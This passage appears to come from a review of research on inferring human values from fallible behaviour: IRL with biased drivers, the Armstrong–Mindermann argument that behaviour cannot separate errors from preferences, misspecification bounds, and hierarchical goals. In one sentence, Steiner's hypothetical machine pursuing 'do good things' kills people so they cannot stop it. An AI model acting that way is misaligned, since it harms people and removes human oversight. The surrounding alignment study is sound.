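V(C) is the reward he would actually get by planning as if only the objects in C existed, |C| is the number of objects in C, and H(C) is his bias. For ice, H(C) is a weight λ times the number of ice patches in C. Suppose λ is −10 and noticing a patch would improve his expected reward by 5. Noticing it then adds 5 − 1 − 10 = −6 to the exponent, so he notices it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(6)), or about 0.002. If the patch were next to a parked car and noticing it would improve his expected reward by 30, the total would be +19 and he would almost certainly notice it. How careful he looks can therefore change from one stretch of road to the next, even though his bias is the same.

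To infer the bias, the observer adds up the probability of the observed drive over all the sets of objects the driver might have noticed. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated drivers, each of whom drove 125 times on simple grid roads with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars much less accurately. A driver who hit a parked car lost 100 points and the drive ended, so most drivers paid attention to the cars whatever their bias. In the formula, if noticing a car has a value of 80, a bias of −10 and a bias of −40 both leave the driver almost certain to notice it. An observer who wants to measure a driver's weaknesses therefore needs to see situations where mistakes carry small penalties.

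They also tested whether a flat model of the driver's preferences could explain his inattention. They ran IRL on 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. IRL was given the true rewards, but it could add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate bonus for ice between cones, and it could adjust the noise and the discount rate. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, a liking for ice didn't explain the driver's mistakes well. But IRL was limited to a small family of rewards, and a more flexible reward function might have fitted better.

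Finally, the researchers moved to a realistic simulator with ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The scenes included cars joining motorways, changing lanes and giving way. In one, a driver who noticed only a car behind him drove straight towards his destination and crashed, although he did not want to. The method recovered biases in how 215 simulated drivers paid attention to other vehicles, using 80 short drives from each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

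The surrounding cars followed routes that people had driven, but the driver under study was a trained program whose rewards and biases Banerjee and colleagues supplied. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic, but doesn't test whether it would work on people. They also treat the reward as known rather than inferring goals, and propose inferring rewards and attention together as future work.

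### Merging on real roads

Studies of real traffic have the opposite problem, with human drivers whose goals nobody recorded. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a model with two layers to predict what happens when one car joins a motorway in front of or behind another. In the upper layer, the joining driver decides whether to merge in front or behind, and the driver already in the lane decides whether to yield or pass. In the lower layer, each driver chooses a path and speed that suit the decision:

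P(path) = Σ P(path | decision) P(decision)

Both layers use a version of the Boltzmann rule in which choices with lower penalties are more likely. A path's penalty depends on features such as speed, acceleration, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and distance from other cars. The model learns how much weight drivers give each feature, separately for each decision, because a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. For a driver merging in front, the features include courtesy, meaning how much he increases the other driver's penalty.

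Sun and colleagues fitted the model to 80 merges on a Californian motorway and tested it on 54 others. On a measure that gives extra weight to dangerous mistakes, its prediction error was 0.205, compared with 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for an older statistical method. Its advantage came from fewer false alarms about aggressive driving and fewer missed dangers. It did worse than both on the part of the measure concerning the manoeuvre that actually happened, with an error of 0.112 compared with 0.056 for the neural network. In 20 tests, its predicted paths over three seconds were off by an average of 0.62 metres.

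The hierarchical model has no parameter for skill, so it attributes clumsy driving to the driver's preferences. Suppose the probability of a jerk of size j is proportional to exp(−θj²), where θ is the weight the driver gives to smoothness. The typical size of the jerks is then proportional to 1/√θ. If a clumsy driver's jerks are twice as large as a smooth driver's, the model will infer that the clumsy driver cares a quarter as much about smoothness, even if he hates being jolted.

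It can also get the upper layer wrong, because Sun and colleagues sorted the merges by the shape of the resulting path. A driver who tried to get in front, misjudged the gap and had to drop back would count as having decided to merge behind. These errors don't necessarily harm prediction, which was the model's purpose and the basis on which they judged it. They had no independent information about what the drivers wanted.

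*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) models drivers as limited in how they reason about each other, not in how well they handle a car. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0 and responds accordingly, a level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1, and so on. For each merge, the method infers each driver's level from their actions while it learns the reward functions for all the merges together.

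Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers whose true rewards they knew, and the inferred rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. The simulated drivers reasoned exactly as the method assumes, so the researchers treat their comparison with other methods in this test as a basic check. They then learned real drivers' rewards from 30 recorded merges and tested the method on another 15. Its predictions of whether a driver would yield were correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a version that fixed everyone's reasoning at one level and 60 per cent for a method that treated one driver as the leader and the other as the follower.

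The choice of ability model also changed what the drivers appeared to want. When the method inferred each driver's level of reasoning, the joining driver seemed to balance progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane seemed to care mainly about progress and comfort. When the method assumed that all drivers reasoned at the same level, both seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. The leader-and-follower method found that the driver in the lane put more weight on either safety or progress, depending on its random starting values.

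Tian and colleagues favour their own result partly because it fits the intuition that drivers with the right of way leave safety to the other driver. It also predicts better, though the test covered only 15 merges. But nobody asked the drivers what mattered to them, so the better prediction could come from a better account of their reasoning, even if the inferred goals are wrong.

Neither study could apply Steiner's proposal, because neither uses inferences about a driver from one journey to interpret the driver's other journeys. Sun and colleagues used five seconds of each merge, and Tian and colleagues treated all levels of reasoning as equally likely at the start of every merge. To apply the proposal on real roads, researchers would have to follow the same people through many kinds of trip and tell them what to aim for on some of those trips.

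## Whether behaviour alone can tell a failure from a preference

An observer can separate the racing driver's goal from his skill if it knows how often each kind of driver misses corners. The example gave these rates, which connect what a driver wants with what he does. An observer that had only behaviour would have to learn that connection as well.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano simplifies the problem by giving the observer unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks that even this version is far from solved.

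Even a model that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and a complete record of the behaviour doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore considers modelling these mistakes the central problem, and he doubts that a model of them would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

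### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a formal argument. They describe a person as a planner-reward pair. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy. All of the person's rationality, bias and clumsiness belongs to p. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if

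p(R) = π

Like Christiano, they assume the observer knows π completely. The observer can already predict every action, so it learns nothing from watching further and can only look for pairs that produce π.

Behaviour alone cannot identify a person's goal, because too many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, since a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. A driver who finishes last in a race may want to win, to lose or to look at the scenery, and each goal fits his behaviour perfectly when combined with a suitable planner.

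The same problem appears in Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The likelihood is a sum over all planners, so it cannot be calculated without P(p), a judgment about which planners are plausible before anyone has watched the person.

Some ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and watching a perfect planner in enough different environments can separate rewards that look alike in one of them. But watching a fallible person in more environments doesn't separate failures from preferences, because different combinations of planner and reward can still explain the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

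A theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Since human behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, the machine can't rule out a loss that large.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Often many theories fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Under the usual prior based on this measure, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability.

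The table applies their argument to the racing driver. The first row gives the explanation most people would accept. The next three are what they call degenerate pairs, and the last reverses the first. The final column shows what follows if we take each supposed want at face value.

| What the driver wants | How he plans | What an assistant would do for him |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, but he steers badly | Help him win |
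| To make exactly the movements he makes | Perfectly | Leave the track wherever he does |
| Nothing | By a routine that ignores his wants | Nothing in particular |
| To avoid the movements he makes | He always picks the action he wants least | Anything he wouldn't do |
| To lose | He picks what serves losing worst, and steers badly | Help him lose |

The degenerate pairs are short, even though they sound contrived. Feeding R into p produces π for any compatible pair, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. A few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. In the second row, for instance, the reward function runs the policy and gives a reward of 1 to the action it outputs and 0 to every other action. The planner then picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If the shortest program for the policy takes a million bits, each degenerate pair may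 take only a hundred more.

The sensible pair also has to contain the policy, and it has to divide that policy into wants and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this division takes many more bits, but they present this as a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. In one experiment the number came from people's social security numbers. A full account of someone's errors would have to give the size of the effect for each kind of product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

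People also disagree about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about lotteries, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the division between errors and preferences depends on who makes it, the policy alone can't determine it. This is a good reason to expect the sensible pair to be longer, though a short general rule for recognising errors would refute the conjecture. Philosophers and economists have long looked for such a rule without agreeing on one.

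Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can express simple operations briefly, and show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem in these languages. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but would probably allow others that combine them, such as a driver who wants nothing on half the corners and exactly what he does on the rest.

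### The driver who wants to lose

The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair is about as simple as the original because it adds only two minus signs to the program. In this account, the driver wants to lose but chooses the worst possible ways to do it. He practises, studies faster laps and brakes before corners, which all make losing less likely, and only his poor steering helps him lose.

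Watching the driver pursue different goals does provide evidence against some wrong explanations. Suppose it takes 40 bits to describe his poor steering, 5 bits to state an ordinary goal, and 50 bits to state a peculiar reward function that makes his exact path on one drive ideal. After one drive, the poor-skill explanation takes 45 bits and the peculiar-reward explanation takes 50. After ten drives with different goals, they take 90 and 500 bits, because the observer describes the steering only once but needs a new peculiar reward for each drive. The simplicity prior then favours poor skill by a factor of 2^410. Charlie Steiner was right on this point to expect varied data to help.

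But the data can't distinguish the reversed pair from the original, because both give every drive the same probability. If the minus signs add 5 bits, the prior makes the reversed pair 32 times less likely, and that factor would still be 32 after a million drives. The factor also depends on the programming language. A language with a shorter command for finding the lowest value than for finding the highest might favour the driver who wants to lose. The data can't rule out the second row of the table either, because a single program can run the layered model of the driver and reward whatever that model does on every drive.

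Adding layers to a model creates more places where it can be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. The driver's upper layer gives his steering a subgoal, such as staying on the track through the next corner. An observer could reverse both the subgoal and the steering, so that the driver aims to leave the track and usually fails, and the predicted movement of the car would be exactly the same.

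### What the replies assume

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they haven't learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and see finding a minimal set of them as the natural next step.

A weak assumption is enough to deal with the reversed pair. Suppose an observer considers every planner as likely as its reverse. Then P(π | R) always equals P(π | −R), and nothing the driver does can change the odds between wanting to win and wanting to lose. Suppose instead that the observer considers only two planners, and thinks that 999 people in 1,000 pursue what they want while one does the opposite. If it starts with even odds on the driver's goal, then after seeing him practise and brake it will put the odds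 that he wants to win at 999 to 1.

One reply is to go further and consider only planners that psychology supports. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that people search for good plans but stop early, and Cundy and Filan assumed that they follow learned routines. Neither model includes a person who seeks out the worst plan. This approach assumes that the real person's planner is in the chosen family, or close to it. The psychological evidence also depends on an assumption, since most experiments on planning gave people a goal and took for granted that they adopted it.

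Resource-rational theories, such as the one by Correa and colleagues, might supply a family of planners on more principled grounds, by treating errors as the result of making the best use of a limited mind. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could help in theory, but it would require knowing the range of environments in which human shortcuts are best, and assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they reject. Christiano similarly objects that the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising is probably reproductive success, which isn't what anyone trying to help a person wants to know.

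Another reply is to restrict the rewards that the observer considers. If these include only goals such as winning, finishing or enjoying the view, the observer can rule out the possibility that the driver wants exactly the movements he makes. Tan Zhi-Xuan hoped that shared cultural expectations would narrow the candidates in this way. For this to work, the expectations must be correct and the observer must share them. An observer from another culture may misread ordinary people, and any observer may misread someone with an unusual goal. The observer also needs some assumptions about planning. An observer who is 99 per cent sure that the driver would rather win than lose, but considers each planner as likely as its reverse, will still be 99 per cent sure whatever the driver does.

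What the driver says about his goal is also behaviour, and Christiano's complete policy already includes the person's answer to every question. Under the reversed pair, saying "I wanted to win" is one more action that defeats the driver's purpose. His statement helps only if the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully. That assumption is sensible for a racing game but less safe for broader values, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

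The last reply is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate it with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and will lose only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

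If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see which version she was. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would calculate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. But whoever read the code would have to know that the variable labelled as Alice's cards really stood for her cards, and the brain has no such labels. In the experiment with the truck and the package, researchers could interpret a brain response as an error signal for a subgoal largely because they had designed the task and knew what the subgoal was.

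Goal inference therefore remains possible despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but it needs assumptions to supply information that data can't. Both of Shah and colleagues' methods for learning the planner depended on such assumptions.

### Errors that remain in a sensible model

Even a model with sensible assumptions will be slightly wrong about people. Christiano thinks this is tolerable in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and simple models of error are roughly right. He doesn't expect it to be tolerable for designing a city or running a company.

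Errors can arise before any inference about goals, when the observer decides what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. If software labels this as an action he chose, the label depends on an assumption about his mental state that the algorithm receiving it can't check.

An observer can also infer the wrong goal by misjudging what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal.

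Long plans cause a further problem because websites have short records of a great many people but rarely follow one person through a whole plan. A company might know that a student read course notes every evening but have no record of the exam or the job the student got afterwards. An observer with this data could watch someone pursue a subgoal for months without seeing the goal it serves.

New situations can expose some of these errors. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 days of boring work, an observer who thinks the person enjoys the work will predict wrongly as soon as a shortcut appears. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse. An observer who thinks Bob values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly with or without the treatment. They conclude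 that standard IRL wouldn't find a person's true values even with data from endless hypothetical situations, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises in ordinary life.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which wrong models still lead to a good enough reward function, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards for "good enough" requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

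An observer that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. Suppose a driver turns into a corner on time with probability 0.5, late with probability 0.3 and early with probability 0.2. The observer correctly infers that turning in on time is best. But it also infers that late is better than early, which is wrong if turning in late puts the car in the gravel and turning in early only loses a moment. In that case the observer fails the stricter standard. It can meet that standard with the wrong value of β, but not if the Boltzmann model is wrong in any other way.

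A driver who usually turns in late fails even the weaker standard, because his most common action isn't the best one. The theorem makes precise why random clumsiness misleads much less than a habit. The older assumption that people are perfectly optimal does worse still, since Skalse and Abate show that it tolerates no error.

They also found that a wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of what actions do, removes the guarantee for nearly any natural model of behaviour. They were surprised by the result for the discount rate, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. For example, suppose a shopper can have a dinner worth 9.5 now or one worth 10 in a minute, and her discount rate is 0.9 per minute. She values the later dinner at 9, so she tends to take the earlier one. An observer that assumes a rate of 0.99 values the later dinner at 9.9. To explain how often she chooses the earlier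 dinner, it must raise its estimate of that dinner's worth to 10.4. An assistant that used this estimate and the 0.99 rate would bring her the earlier dinner, although at that rate her true rewards favour the later one, at 9.9 against 9.5.

This analysis classifies inferred rewards only as right or wrong. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct answer, but left the question open. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces the two standards with a distance between reward functions, which is zero exactly when the functions rank all policies in the same order. Even by this measure, a very mild error in the model can badly distort the inferred reward.

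### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first give a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the observer's model, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards.

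The construction makes the person overvalue tiny regions around exactly the actions that the observer saw. These regions hardly affect the overall difference between the person and the model, but all the data comes from them. Hong and colleagues think that real people's errors are unlikely to fall in just the places that would mislead the observer.

They then prove that, under certain assumptions, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward:

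E[ (θ̃ − θ)² ] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ is the true value of whatever the observer wants to know about the reward, θ̃ is the inferred value, and E is the average over the data the person might produce. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the person's choices and the model's predictions. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, or an error of about 0.2. Halving that error requires reducing D to a quarter of its value.

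The proof assumes that the data would identify a single reward if the model were right. It also assumes strong log-concavity, with c measuring its strength. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as the reward for something rises, it must not become attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

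Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task in which this fails, and the same thing can happen at a road junction. Suppose the left road leads to two shops, worth θ and 10 − θ, and the right road leads to one worth 6. A good planner turns left if θ is below 4 or above 6, and right if it is in between. A left turn is therefore evidence that θ is either low or high. People who plan in layers may often create this situation, because the same first step can be part of several errands.

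The hopeful result also held in experiments. In one, a simulated person on a grid could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer reward of 1, with a 30 per cent chance of slipping on each move. The observer had to infer the goal's value. When the person underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted, small differences between the person's behaviour and the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

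The theory alone wouldn't have promised this. For a person with false beliefs about the effects of actions, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the size of the false belief. With the grid's five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount rate γ of 0.98, this is 75,000 × Δ, so a false belief of size 0.01 gives a limit of 750. The observer considered only goal values from 1 to 4 and the true value was 3, so its squared error could never exceed 4 anyway. Unless c was very large, the limit was useless in practice, and the evidence for small errors comes from the experiments.

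For a test with people, they recorded ten players of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was. It began with a model of nearly perfect flying, and its estimates improved steadily as the researchers mixed in more of the imitated human policy. This is encouraging, but the improvements came from adding the policy that produced the data, which psychologists don't have when they try to improve their models.

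Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* how much can go wrong without such improvements. They compared an observer that knew a simulated person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rational choices. The wrong assumption harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who sees at most four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid, unaware of another at the top. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. This doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's list of harmless errors, because a short-sighted person's most common action needn't be the best one.

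### How the hopeful and pessimistic results fit together

The Lunar Lander result is also compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The observer knew that the players wanted to land on the pad, which ruled out a wish to crash, and had to infer only one number, the pad's position. Hong and colleagues started from the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary, and measured how well inference works given that assumption.

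Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate partly because the two groups measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the numbers that describe the rewards. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticises this measure because multiplying every reward by 100 produces a huge difference without changing any preference, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. The paper instead uses a distance that ignores scale.

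Suppose a person chooses the left road 51 per cent of the time, but a small error in the model leads the observer to interpret the behaviour as if the figure were 49 per cent. With β at 1, the inferred advantage of the left road changes from 0.04 to −0.04. This error is trivial by Hong and colleagues' measure (0.0064), but it is the largest possible by the scale-free measure, because the inferred preference is the exact opposite of the true one.

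Which measure is more useful depends on why the choices were nearly even. If the person hardly cares which road to take, mistaking the preference does little harm. But a very unskilled driver may care a great deal about winning and still act correctly only slightly more often than not. For him, a small error in the model could make a strong wish to win look like a wish to lose.

Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that a small error in the inferred reward can grow when a machine uses that reward in some new environments, so they set no limit on how badly the machine might perform there. They warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its assumptions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

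## Which layer of a plan expresses a person's values

Suppose an observer has found the right hierarchy for a driver's plan. It knows that he wants to get to work, has chosen the scenic road, and steers well. It still has to decide which of these layers to count as his values. The simplest rule is to count only the top goal and treat everything below it as a means. By this rule, an assistant that knew a faster road should take it, even though the driver would miss the scenery.

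### A robot that turns on the music

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, used corporations to illustrate the problem to Stuart Armstrong. A company won't perfectly maximise shareholder value, because its employees don't always act in its interest. Hadfield-Menell asked whether someone could still deduce from the company's behaviour and internal structure that shareholder value is its true goal.

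Armstrong replied with a simplified version of Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's robot. The robot has to put object A into storage, but object B is in the way, so the plan calls on a lower layer to grip B. For some reason, this layer turns on music first. Armstrong wrote two short programs that would both produce this behaviour.

In the first program, the goal is to have B in the gripper, and the program contains a false rule that turning on the radio will achieve this. The robot tries the radio, which doesn't move B, and then grips B in the ordinary way. In the second program, the goal is both to grip B and to have enjoyment, which the radio provides. The robot can make the same movements in both programs, but turning on the radio is a mistake in the first and serves part of the goal in the second.

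Observing the robot in more varied situations could help to tell the two programs apart. If B were already in the gripper, the first program would have nothing left to do, while the second would still turn on the radio. But Armstrong's problem remains even for someone who can read the code and see that the second program is running. The goal of the whole robot could still be to store A, to have music on, or some mixture of the two. The answer depends largely on what the lower layer is, which might be a person following a manager's instructions or a part of a brain that the rest of the brain doesn't endorse.

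Armstrong concludes that the goal is underspecified unless the system has meta-preferences, or preferences about its own preferences. If another part of the robot reviewed the layers and recommended deleting the enjoyment goal, that would be a strong sign that the robot's goal was storage alone. In a company, the legal and personnel departments might instead protect decent working conditions even when this did nothing for shareholders. Without such evidence, Armstrong considers many answers equally valid.

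His follow-up, *Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, sets aside the possibility that a layer has interests of its own. A layer's job is then to do what the layer above needs. In this version, the lower layer's only plan is to turn on the radio and grip B. If a higher layer is meant to minimise steps, turning on the radio wastes one. If a higher layer has the goal of keeping the radio on, the plan is good, even though the lower layer was never given that goal. An observer therefore can't judge a layer by its own stated goal and has to look at everything above it.

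### The scenic road to work

The driver's scenic road takes 35 minutes, and the motorway takes 25. If he wrongly believes that the scenic road is quicker, he resembles the first program, and an assistant that takes the motorway is helping him. If he likes the view, he resembles the second program, and Armstrong's answer depends on what he thinks of that preference. He may get up ten minutes early to make time for the drive, or he may keep arriving late, regret it, and ask a colleague to drive him so that he won't be tempted.

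But an observer has to interpret getting up early like any other behaviour. It could be a habit left over from an old job. Armstrong accepts that even with assumptions about a system's structure, there may not be enough information to settle on one goal. Still, setting an alarm is clearer evidence of the person's goal than the drive itself because, like the racing driver's decision to practise, it takes no driving skill.

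If the driver has no opinion about his liking for the view, Armstrong's conclusion seems too weak. Armstrong says that, as an outside observer, he would give a layer more weight the more it resembled an independent being and the more its enjoyment resembled true enjoyment. The driver's enjoyment is real and his own, so an assistant should preserve the view unless the driver objects. This is a moral judgment the observer brings to the hierarchy, and Armstrong allows such judgments to override meta-preferences too. For example, he would still value the people in a slave state even if the state's goals were clear at every level and gave those people no weight.

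Philosophers have a similar idea. Harry Frankfurt argued that freedom of action depends on acting on a desire with which one identifies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Charlie Steiner applies something like this to value learning in *New year, new research agenda post*. He imagines that he smokes and that a model predicts his behaviour well by assuming he wants cigarettes. He would still want any model of him to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. Steiner proposes that a machine start with rough rules for modelling people, use them to infer higher-order preferences like this one, adjust the rules slightly to fit those preferences, and repeat.

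This procedure needs initial rules about which preferences to treat as biases, and Steiner lists the choice of those rules as an unsolved problem. Asking people directly could help, but it may also change their preferences. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* argues that people's conceptions of themselves are partly self-fulfilling. A driver who decides, when asked, that he is the kind of person who loves the scenic road may come to love it more.

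### Values in the way people break down a task

Steiner's context agents, which plan by moving between small models of the world, have values spread across more than one layer. In his grocery example, the lower layers lead the person to a shop rather than the neighbour's kitchen. A machine that adopted only the goal "get groceries" would have no reason to prefer the shop if the kitchen were closer.

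Steiner's larger example is a machine with the goal "do good things". If it has only that goal, it might find the easiest thing that counts as good, then kill people so they can't stop it. If it also breaks the task down as people do, it chooses a cause, decides to cure malaria, and then does so. The intermediate layers rule out most possible plans, including the disastrous ones.

He admits that the machine needs to learn a great deal from people before its contexts can fill in the right details, which undermines his hope that it could form contexts without supervision. He also doubts whether it even makes sense to "give" a context agent's values to a superintelligence, because the agent's goals and decision-making are mixed together. Someone could hand over a utility function and ask for better planning, but improving a context agent's planning might change its values.

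The machine may also miss plans that are better than anything a person would think of. Steiner is comfortable with this, and would treat a preference for plans people can understand as a legitimate expression of human values. A commenter suggested this was a bit like telling the machine not to think creatively. Steiner replied that a context agent could still decide to design a new solution. He conceded that the reward functions in his contexts aren't meant to extend to new states, but he considers this a key feature of the model.

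A more awkward problem is that the way people break down tasks reflects their ignorance as well as their values. The traveller in Cundy and Filan's example takes a taxi without thinking of borrowing a bicycle, just as the shopper never thinks of robbing the neighbour. An assistant could find out why an option is missing from a plan by mentioning it. The traveller might be glad to hear about the bicycle, whereas the shopper would be appalled by the suggestion of robbery. But nobody could check every missing option in this way.

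Someone who wants to keep the rule about top goals could also reply that the shopper has several, including avoiding harm to the neighbour, and that the observer mistakenly listed only one. But a complete list would have to cover situations the shopper has never faced.

### Inferring values from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) discusses this difficulty. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

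De Font-Reaulx argues that most values are connected in this way. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities represent the person's own beliefs. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. The impact is −5 − (−15) = 10. If she values the injection itself at −1, being vaccinated is worth 9 to her. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −1.

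An observer using standard IRL might conclude instead that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. De Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function can represent how much she values the vaccination but not why. Without knowing why, the observer can't infer that she also wants to avoid flu, and might offer her a second injection when she no longer needs one.

De Font-Reaulx's approach is an alternative to copying the shopper's layers. An observer that knows she cares about her neighbour can work out that she would object to robbing him, and can also predict her attitude to an option that nobody has considered before. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is why people can predict each other's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes. He argues that statistical methods can recommend music but have no precedents to learn from in such cases.

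Almost everyone agrees about scorpions and catastrophes, and the paper reports no experiment on values that differ from person to person. De Font-Reaulx also cites studies suggesting that brains calculate expected value, but these don't show that a manageable set of basic values generates all the others. The same action can also serve different ends. Miriam, for example, may have been vaccinated because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a person who smokes only because they think it does little harm.

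### Means mistaken for ends

Counting only the top goal of a plan as something the person values leaves out too much, but counting every layer includes things the person wants only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

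Their main example shows that even a small confusion of this kind can be disastrous. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. At each step, it has a small probability ε of moving to a subgoal, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay for any number of steps or go to the final goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the start.

If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, an agent that keeps pursuing the final goal earns about 0.19 per step on average. If the observer mistakenly gives the subgoal a reward of 1, pursuing the final goal appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying at the subgoal appears to earn 1. A machine that maximises the inferred reward will therefore stay at the subgoal forever and earn a true average of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

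Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state task. Apart from scale, they write the mistaken reward as a mixture

r̂ = (1 − w) r + w V

where r is the true reward, V is the value of a state, including what it is likely to lead to, and w is the degree of confusion. However small w is, the machine gets stuck at the subgoal if M is large enough and ε small enough.

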